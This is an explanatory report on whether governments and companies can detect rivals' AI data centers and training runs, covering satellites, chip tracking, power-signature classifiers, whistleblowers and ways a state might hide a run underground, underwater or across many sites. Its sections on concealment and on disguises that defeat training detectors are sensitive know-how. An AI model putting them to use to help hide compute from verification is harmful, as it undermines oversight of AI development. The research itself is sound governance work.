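A utility's records show how much electricity a customer uses. A data center's demand is high and changes little between day and night, unlike that of most commercial buildings. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, which are data centers full of specialized chips. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts. A rival would also need access to the utility's records, and a foreign government is unlikely to provide it. Those records also won't show electricity that a site generates itself.

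Thermal satellites could supply some of the missing information by measuring heat from roofs, chillers and substations. Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a working data center might stand out because its temperature stays within a narrow range all day. In principle, this would distinguish a running data center from one that is finished but idle, which an ordinary photograph rarely can.

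Most of the practical claims come from companies that sell these images. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that the company's 3.5-meter-resolution images can show a data center starting up days or weeks before any announcement. The company also advertises monitoring in any weather, although thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light. SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that it could look at a site up to 20 times a day, but only with a future group of satellites.

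*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, from a second vendor, SynMax, describes a 50 MW building at the Vineland data center whose rooftop cooling was fully installed in March 2026. SynMax judged from its thermal review that the building was not yet operating, five months after its reported start date. If that is right, anyone relying on the cooling equipment alone would have counted 50 MW that the owner was not using.

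An observer still cannot tell from heat what work a site is doing. SatVu illustrates its service with a picture of a bitcoin mine in Texas, whose chips and chillers also give off heat day and night. Scher and Thiergart think observers are unlikely to be able to tell AI data centers from other kinds in ordinary satellite pictures, and may even have trouble telling data centers from other industrial buildings.

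Combining several signatures helps, but only up to a point. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, a 2026 paper, uses public information about data centers' infrastructure to pick out those oriented toward AI. Its statistical model learned from sites with public evidence of AI hardware or AI work, but had no list of sites known to be free of AI, because a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that a site isn't used for AI. The model can therefore rank sites by how likely they are to be used for AI, but it can't firmly classify them. Distinguishing training from inference inside an AI data center is harder still.

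### How small a data center can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how detectable data centers of different sizes are when nobody is trying to hide them. They assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, somewhat less than the whole-site figure of 1.4 kilowatts used above.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large site with extensive cooling and power equipment | Yes |
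| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square meters | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much less often |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents has unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. But the United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, almost all of them below that size, which means more than 150,000 small buildings have a cooling tower. An analyst has to distinguish a data center's towers, which are taller and more numerous, from the small units found on some rooftops.

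Smaller data centers are also more common. A 2023 estimate, which probably missed some Chinese and corporate sites, put the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of American businesses each use about as much electricity as a 0.1 MW data center.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW threshold comes from a single analysis. In that analysis, Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into data centers and other buildings, and it recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample. It missed the only four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Since he had no examples between 3.2 and 10 MW, the test can't show where in that range detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

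The test measures missed detections among known data centers, not how many false alarms a search of a whole country would produce.

The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten. It doubts that analysts can reliably find even data centers of 50 to 100 MW without knowing their locations, because the buildings may look too ordinary. Part of the disagreement is about the task, since it is easier to recognize a data center in a picture of the right place than to find the right place in millions of pictures.

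Cost is unlikely to stop a government from searching for data centers. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost about $145 million, less than 1% of the cost of building a gigawatt data center. The images would have to be sharp enough, and somebody would have to check the sites that software flagged. Still, a major power could easily afford the search, and could reduce the cost by looking only near large power lines.

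The lower limit matters more if a rival worries about smaller training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposed international agreements, including one that would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and one that would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than nine months, in a data center that is hard to overlook. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 H100s could finish in 29 days and would need no more cooling than a large hotel. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If a dangerous model eventually needs only a small run, satellite monitoring that works well today may stop being useful, even if nobody tries to hide anything.

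### Known owners and unknown addresses

Outsiders can also use chip sales to estimate how many advanced AI chips exist and who bought them, because only a few companies make the chips and their main components. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips (78%) to their owners, while the data centers that Epoch AI had located held only 15%.

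These figures are for H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership explains that the estimates start from chipmakers' revenue, not from following chips to buildings. Nvidia has reported that its largest cloud customers account for around half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI combines this with analysts' estimates and the customers' own spending, assigns about 21% of that revenue to Microsoft, and allocates chips roughly in proportion. This gives a reasonable idea of how much computing capacity Microsoft owns, but not where it is.

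The 15% figure also comes from a different count. In November 2025, Epoch AI had located 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. That would be only 12% of 20.2 million. Epoch AI had looked for only the largest American sites and had barely begun on other countries, so the low figure did not mean that owners were hiding the rest.

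By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI, a private research group, estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. The range is wide partly because nobody outside the industry knows the world total precisely. Epoch AI tripled its coverage in about a year using mostly public information, so a government with its own satellites and spies could presumably locate more of that capacity.

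The owners are also easier to identify in some countries than in others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies hold over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and it gives separate estimates for most of their holdings. It counts Chinese companies, which hold just over 5%, as a single group. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, 1.12 million belong to this Chinese group and 3.36 million to other buyers.

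Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. This gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because that many chips in one place could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about two weeks. But they are probably scattered among many owners, and connecting them would be a large project with detectable signs of its own.

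Smuggling makes the figures for China less certain. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, but cites an estimate that smugglers sent more than 100,000 Nvidia chips there in 2024, some of them H100s and others an older, slower model. If the estimate is roughly right, smuggling in that year alone supplied about as many chips as the run in the example needs, although they may have gone to many different buyers.

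Sales records also don't show when chips start running or who uses them. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months can pass between delivery and when a cluster starts working. The owner of the chips may not be the user, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies.

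People can sometimes reveal who owns a data center at a particular site. Construction workers, technicians and suppliers know where the data center is and may tell a journalist or a foreign intelligence service. Job advertisements may show that a company is hiring technicians in an unexpected town. The researchers who design the model are less useful sources, because they can start and monitor a training run from another city. Small data centers, which satellites are most likely to miss, also have the fewest human sources because they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

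## How well could a large training run be hidden?

To hide a training run the size of Grok 4's, a government would have to conceal a site drawing about 140 megawatts, or use fewer chips and wait years for the result. It has little reason to hide a run while its rivals train openly, but it might try if it had signed an agreement limiting training or feared that a rival would sabotage the site.

Nobody has good evidence about how well a large training run could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that deliberate concealment is under-investigated. They think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that monitors could not fully rule out a hidden facility of between 10,000 and 100,000. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that data centers big enough for the largest runs cannot be hidden because they use too much power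 and land. But he cites Epoch AI's catalog, which relies mostly on public information and so is weak evidence of what a state determined to hide a site could do. Koopmanschap and Barten's more cautious view seems better supported.

A state could try to hide a run in several ways, and each leaves a monitor with different evidence:

| Hiding place | What a monitor would lose | What it might still detect | Main cost to the owner |
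|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised industrial building | The look of a data center | Heat, power supply, and deliveries that don't fit the supposed business | Probably the smallest |
| Underground site | The building and most of its equipment | Digging, power supply, and the place where heat comes out | Excavation and a longer build |
| Underwater site | Nearly everything visible from orbit once it is running | Shipyards, cable-laying ships, repair visits, and sound at close range | High cost, long delays and difficult repairs |
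| Many small sites | Any single large signature | Chip purchases and the people involved | More chips for a worse model |

### Disguised buildings and underground sites

A disguised data center is easy to detect in satellite images, but the disguise leads analysts to mistake it for another kind of building. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider disguise the easiest kind of concealment. Equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, staff come and go as they would at any factory, and the construction looks unremarkable.

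Larger sites are harder to disguise. Few kinds of factory draw 140 megawatts day and night, so a data center that does has few things it could pass for. If it posed as an aluminum smelter, an analyst could check whether trains and trucks were bringing in raw material and taking out metal. Many more kinds of business draw 10 megawatts, so a monitor looking for a data center of that size would have far more innocent sites to check.

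An underground site hides the building itself. Teague and colleagues mention mines and excavated caverns with their own power supply, where the construction might look like mining or civil engineering. Technicians can still reach the computers, so the site need not be much less reliable.

But the heat has to come out somewhere. Removing 140 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 3.3 cubic meters of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every twelve or thirteen minutes. Doing it with air takes more than 11,000 cubic meters a second. The surrounding rock can't absorb the heat, which would spread only a few meters into it over a 145-day run. A thermal satellite might therefore find a warm stream or vent where no data center is visible. But working mines also pump out warm air and water, so the monitor would again have a detection it couldn't classify. Geophysical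 sensors, which pick up signals such as ground vibrations, might help. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that concealment can suppress these signals too, and they don't estimate how small a site would have to be to escape detection by these sensors.

### Data centers on the seabed

An underwater data center is a set of sealed steel capsules on the seabed, joined to the shore by a cable that carries power and data. The sea cools the computers, so the site doesn't need the cooling towers and chillers that analysts look for on land. Microsoft ran a capsule with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Less than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan.

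Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a leading model this way, using 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts. The rest of the servers and the network would bring that to about 150, and newer, denser hardware might raise it to 200. The hidden site would need 75 to 100 capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Each would draw 2 megawatts, compared with 0.24 for Microsoft's capsule, and would be larger than any that outsiders have verified.

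Power and cooling would be manageable, since undersea cables already carry much larger loads. Repairs are the main obstacle. In a big cluster, technicians constantly reseat connectors, clean optical fibers and replace failed links. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. The owner could install many spare links, but Teague and colleagues still expect severe delays. They conclude that only a wealthy state that cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed would try it.

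**Heat** would rarely give the site away. The warming of the water is roughly

heat output / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing),

where the heat capacity is per cubic meter. In a nearly still lake, 150 megawatts released across a site 300 meters wide would warm the water by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when less of the water mixes. A satellite might notice that. Along most open coasts, currents spread the heat so thinly that the warming is smaller than the sea's natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Satellites have followed the warm plume of a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant is rated at about 5,900 megawatts and releases its heat at the surface. SatVu's sharper thermal images don't solve the problem, because measuring sea temperature accurately requires longer wavelengths than its satellites use.

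**Sound** is a somewhat better clue. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, at 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate the source level of the whole site at 127 to 147 decibels, give or take 15. If the figures are comparable, that is louder than Miasnikov's "quiet" submarine. Unlike a submarine, a data center can't slow down or move away. The sonar equation gives a detection range of 3 to 60 kilometers in shallow water, but Teague and colleagues consider 5 to 20 kilometers more realistic because the seabed absorbs some of the sound.

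The American seabed network that tracked Soviet submarines would be little help in finding an underwater data center. It picks up sound that travels through a deep layer of the ocean, and today's data center capsules lie in about 35 meters of water near the coast. Even a monitor close enough to hear a data center's hum could not be sure what was making it, because ships' generators, offshore platforms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. A single offshore wind turbine may be louder than the whole data center. To identify the source, the monitor would probably have to send a small uncrewed vehicle to image the seabed with active sonar.

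**Shipping** is the part of the project most likely to be detected. Satellites can't see the capsules, but they can see the industry that installs them. Around 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle cables for this much power. They carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can pick out a ship that has switched its transponder off. The capsules need pressure-resistant hulls like those of submarines, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Once the run began, repair vessels would probably have to return repeatedly.

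Teague and colleagues therefore expect a monitor to catch such a site during construction or maintenance, if at all. They don't rule out complete concealment, because a cable that the owner laid before anyone was watching, or as part of ordinary commercial work, might attract no attention. They judge that hiding a site on the seabed is much harder than hiding one in a factory or a mine. They made detailed calculations only for the seabed, but their judgment is reasonable because a technician can walk into a factory or a mine to replace a broken part.

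### Listening off another country's coast

A country's territorial sea extends 12 nautical miles, or about 22 kilometers, from its coast. If a data center lay 5 kilometers offshore, a microphone just outside the limit would be about 17 kilometers away, near the far end of the expected detection range. To detect the data center reliably, a rival would have to place the microphone inside the territorial sea.

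A state searching covertly for a rival's underwater data centers could send a submarine or a ship posing as a civilian vessel, or drop listening buoys from an aircraft. The coastal state might detect any of these, and it could not tell whether the intruder was looking for computers or for its navy. Such searches would bring more submarines into shallow, disputed waters like those off Murmansk, where two collided in 1992.

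Rivals could avoid this by agreeing to let each other install seabed microphones or survey suspicious areas. Teague and colleagues argue that a state which refused would arouse suspicion. But an innocent state could also have a strong reason to refuse, so the monitor would learn very little from a refusal. A microphone that can pick up a transformer at 10 kilometers might also pick up a submarine leaving port, and both Russia and China keep their missile submarines near home. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, in which monitoring good enough to prove compliance also helps an attacker.

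### Training spread over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading a run. In the first, one company links several of its own data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* suggests building data centers near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare, and running them as one. Satellites can still see each of these sites, but an analyst who assumes that the biggest run must fit in the biggest site will underestimate how large a run the owner can carry out.

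The second way is to pool chips from many small sites over the internet. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and from time to time the sites exchange their changes and average them. If they do this less often, they send less data, but the copies drift further apart, so averaging them wastes some of the training.

So far, decentralized training runs have been much smaller than frontier runs. The largest in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, at most about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Rahman reports that, as of May 2026, the largest published run using the leading family of methods was Covenant-72B, with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still within the 2025 range. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* also put the largest successful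 run at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

Epoch AI calculated that decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade, because the small companies and volunteers behind these projects are unlikely to gather enough chips. It expects slow internet connections to be a lesser problem.

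The thousandfold gap is therefore weak evidence about what a state could do, since a state might already have the chips. Cost is a better argument against a secret distributed run. Rahman's model suggests that at ordinary broadband speeds, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP spread over many small sites costs about three times as much as the same run in one place. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the hardware would cost $3.8 billion, and the resulting model would be about as good as one trained centrally with a fifth of the computation. A run like Grok 4's would be five times larger again. These figures are uncertain because Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with up to 250 times as many.

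A monitor looking for a run like this would have no large building to find. It could watch internet traffic, but nearly all of it is encrypted, so only its volume and route are visible, and Rahman doubts that these would be enough. He rates several methods by how well they would work against a private developer and against a state:

| Method | Against a private developer | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
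| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |
| A chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are his own judgments. The registry's rating assumes chips that can prove their location, which current hardware can't do. Many of the chips already in use could not be upgraded to do this, so the registry would have a large gap for years.

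### How many chips could be missing?

All four kinds of concealment require chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips instead of hoping to find secret data centers, partly because distributed training can spread one run across many data centers.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for, which limits how much computing capacity could be hidden. At a single site, physical signatures such as power draw probably set a lower limit. A million H100s in one place would draw about 1.4 gigawatts, making the site one of the largest AI data centers in the world and very hard to overlook. If the chips were spread over many sites, the number of missing chips would be the more important limit.

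That count depends on accurate ownership records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000. Nobody knows how many cases went undetected, so Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips. It also made a separate estimate from the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China, which gave a largely overlapping range.

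Records may list smuggled chips under the wrong owner, because someone bought them legally before they disappeared. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the difference could be worth about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 100,000 in the example run. The smuggling allegation is unproven, and the chips may have gone to many buyers or never reached China. But the case shows that a small share of missing chips could be enough for a large run. If just 1% of the 15.7 million chips with a known owner are not where that owner is supposed to keep them, 157,000 are missing.

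Monitors cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, because enough chips could be unaccounted for to fill one, and a disguised or buried site of that size might be mistaken for something else.

At the upper end, the facility would have about a tenth of the capacity of the largest known sites. Training computation is growing fivefold a year, so a tenfold gap amounts to about 17 months of growth. A state with a hidden site would therefore probably not overtake a rival that was training openly, but it could gain a large lead over a rival that had agreed to stop.

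### What people could reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six main ways of checking compliance, and half of them depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It treats satellite images as a supplement. A technician's report, unlike a satellite image, doesn't depend on how the site looks from outside.

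Hiding a site from satellites can also mean telling more people about it. Rahman points out that buying, installing and repairing computers in hundreds of places takes many more workers than running one data center. Suppose that each person who knows the secret has one chance in a thousand of revealing it to a foreign government. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one talks is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

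With 100 people that is about 10%, with 1,000 it is 63%, and with 3,000 it is 95%.

In practice the chances vary and depend on one another. A state can pick people it trusts and punish those who talk, and many workers may not know what the computers are for. The *Mechanisms* report expects whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and says both have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Rahman is the most pessimistic about whether whistleblower programs would work against states. The American program he takes as a model pays informants 10 to 30% of any resulting penalty, but one country's program can't easily reach people who work for another country's government.

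Much depends on whether there is an agreement, because interviews need the permission of the state under suspicion. Without that permission, a government must rely on spies and defectors, and other countries will find it hard to check its claims. An informant may also be mistaken, or may invent a story for the reward. The government can't always publish its evidence without exposing the source, so a state that it wrongly accuses may have no specific claim to rebut.

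Human sources are most useful when combined with the other methods, because each method fails for different reasons. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden facility, and that a satellite search would detect such a facility half the time. If the search finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 11%. If chip accounting and human sources also find nothing, and each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a facility, it falls to about 3%. The real success rates are unknown, since nobody can count the hidden facilities that every method has missed.

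## Can rivals tell what each other's computers are being used for?

Finding a rival's data center shows how much computing its owner could do, but not what the owner is doing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' requests or run small experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments, not to answering requests or training runs. An analyst who inferred a giant training run because the company's buildings were drawing full power that year would probably have been wrong.

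A training run may also be spread over several sites, as GPT-4.5's was. An observer who correctly classified the work at one site would still underestimate the size of the run.

### How training and inference differ

The chips in a large training run work in sync. Each uses its share of the examples to calculate how the model's internal numbers should change. The chips then exchange results, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests arrive irregularly and the software keeps adding and removing them.

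Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, calculate that to detect this pulse, a meter on the site's power supply would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Neither a thermal satellite that passes 20 times a day nor an electricity bill provides readings that often. A rival would have to install the meter secretly or with the owner's permission.

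Training also moves far more data between chips than answering questions does. If a model has 100 billion internal numbers of two bytes each, a full set of changes is 200 gigabytes, and the chips may have to exchange one at every step. An answer of a thousand words takes up a few kilobytes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this difference by letting groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. The groups could send out text, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. A single group could still train a small model, and owners may find ways to train with less communication.

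Timing is a weaker clue. Customers send fewer requests at night, while a training run continues around the clock. But an owner can fill the quiet hours with experiments or inference that isn't urgent.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the difference

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. It tries a set of problems, usually several times each, and a program or another model scores the answers. The training software then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely, and the improved model tries again. Developers rely on this method to teach models to reason through long problems.

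In reinforcement learning, a model produces its attempts by inference, using the same kind of software that serves customers. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which producing the attempts took from about 70% to over 90% of the time in each training step. In their own, smaller tests it took 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length.

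If generation takes 80% of the chip time, even a perfectly accurate monitor would classify four chips in five as doing inference. *ReFlow* (2026) describes newer systems in which some machines generate attempts while others update the model. An owner could presumably put most of the generating machines in another building, which would look like an ordinary inference site.

The generating machines need regular copies of the updated model, and someone monitoring the network might notice these large transfers. Reinforcement learning can also leave some chips idle while they wait for the longest attempts to finish, which might produce a slow rhythm in the power draw. But newer systems reduce this waiting by letting the updating machines use attempts from a slightly older version of the model.

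*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. The two overlap in the computing they involve, and a finished model can become more capable if its owner uses more computation for each answer. A rival worried about capability would then have reason to watch inference too.

### How accurately can a monitor classify the work?

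Researchers have tried to identify what a chip is doing from measurements taken at three distances from it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it running 17 AI models, in both training and inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Training stood out mostly when the chip updated the model's weights. This step moves a lot of data to and from memory but requires little calculation, so the power briefly dips.

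*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) instead used the sensors built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and other quantities once a second. This method needs no extra equipment, but an owner who controls the software could falsify the readings.

Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data to study a meter for a whole facility. The pulse of a real training run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. They therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators use to follow a tone whose pitch drifts.

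| | Tested on | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, one chip | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine models of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96% of runs detected within five minutes | As few as 27% of five-minute periods detected, but 87% of runs within a day |

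The hardest disguise for the power probe to detect was a mix of inference and a kind of training that changes only a small set of added numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule to detect the dip in power, which caught nearly all of this disguised training. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69%. Varying the amount of work in each step was the best disguise against the facility meter. It didn't slow training, but the model learned less from each example, so a small test model needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

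These results are encouraging for a monitor that already has access, but false alarms add up quickly. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3% of other work for training, so it might flag 3,000 chips at a 100,000-chip site that is doing no training. The facility meter's false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period would produce almost three false alarms a day. The one-day figure in the table comes from a stricter test, which combines many periods and has a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand per day.

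The facility results may not carry over to a real data center. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the pulse, and Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents, can also have a regular cycle. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three ways of training a model, but not reinforcement learning, so their test does not show how a classifier would handle a run that is mostly inference.

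### Why computation is an imperfect sign of progress

Even a government that measured a rival's training runs exactly could misjudge how capable the resulting models were. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose quality and low cost surprised many Americans. The Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy compares the shock to that of Sputnik in 1957, and uses both cases to argue that governments find it hard to judge how far a rival's technology has advanced.

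A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, estimates that the initial training of a later version, R1-0528, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. At the rate assumed earlier for the Grok 4 example, 1,000 H100s could do this in 87 days. A site of that size draws about 1.4 megawatts and is hard to pick out from orbit. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and all earlier experiments, so DeepSeek must have needed more computing than this. Still, an observer who watched only for the largest sites could have missed an important training run.

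American developers can mislead an observer too. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 probably used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, on a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that if GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, its initial training would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. A rival that measured progress in FLOP would have concluded that OpenAI was falling back.

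Some people in Washington drew a similar conclusion after trying the product. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, a commentary, complains that officials were quickly deciding that GPT-5 had failed and that AI would not improve much more. It argues that the main GPT-5 models were the best of their kind and that a botched launch had hidden this. If that is right, people can misjudge a rival's model even when they can use it directly.

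Computing power still limits what a developer can do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Nobody could reliably detect experiments that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer needs a bigger cluster to find out which ones work at scale. A rival's computing capacity is therefore better evidence of what it could attempt than of what it has achieved.

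An AI model leaves no physical trace when it becomes capable. After the first Soviet nuclear test, British and American aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. The Modern War Institute doubts that a breakthrough in AI will leave similar evidence. It adds that some senior American officials refused to accept even the dust as proof until they saw other intelligence.

### What the United States and China can see

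China can learn more about American data centers from public records than the United States can about Chinese ones, but the United States can study many Chinese models closely. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces, so anyone can download a model and test it for as long as they like. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to their models.

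Selling access to a model still lets rivals learn from it. According to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, an American official said DeepSeek's next model probably relied on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If so, DeepSeek learned from leading models without seeing their weights or the computers that trained them.

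In February 2026, shortly before the expected release of DeepSeek's model, Arab News reported that the same official said DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The official said the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek was expected to remove technical traces of them from the model before publishing it.

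If this is correct, American intelligence had identified a Chinese training run and the company behind it before the model came out, which it could hardly have done from satellite pictures alone. But the official would not say how the government knew, DeepSeek did not respond to questions, and other countries had no way to check the claim.

Suppliers have been another source of information. In January 2026 the chairman of a US House committee, citing documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia, wrote that the company had given DeepSeek extensive technical help (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) adds that the help concerned R1 and a weaker chip, the H800. An American company therefore knew a good deal about how a Chinese developer worked, but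 Congress learned of it only later.

Americans may learn less this way in future. DeepSeek let the Chinese chipmaker Huawei work with its V4 model for several weeks before release, but did not give the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD the same access, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. Chipmakers usually get such access so that new models run well on their chips. If export controls push Chinese developers toward Chinese chips, the controls will also reduce what the United States knows about those developers' work.

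Neither the American nor the Chinese government can learn much about models that the other side never releases. China's published models show at least what its companies could do some months earlier, but the state could have better ones. American security leaves Beijing similarly uncertain, because protecting a model's weights from theft also prevents a rival from discovering that the model is less capable than the rival feared.

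It is hard to say which country sees more overall. China probably knows more about American construction, and the United States probably knows more about China's finished models and imported chips. From this knowledge, neither can reliably tell what the other is training today.

### What developers know about their competitors

Competing companies read the same permits and satellite images as foreign governments, but also have sources that few governments can match. Some cloud companies that rent chips to AI developers also develop their own models. Rahman and Tajdari designed their classifier partly for cloud companies that want to know whether a customer is secretly training a model. A cloud company could use the same readings to learn about a competitor, though its contracts may forbid this.

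Researchers take information with them when they change jobs. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to leading AI development. One who moves to a competitor may know which large training runs failed and which methods the old employer has abandoned, neither of which can be learned from a released model. This knowledge soon goes out of date, and the researcher may have promised not to share it.

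Released models are the most dependable source of information about a rival. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its competitor Anthropic. OpenAI could make that comparison without knowing how Anthropic had trained its model, but it could not use Claude 3.6 Sonnet to find out what Anthropic was training next.

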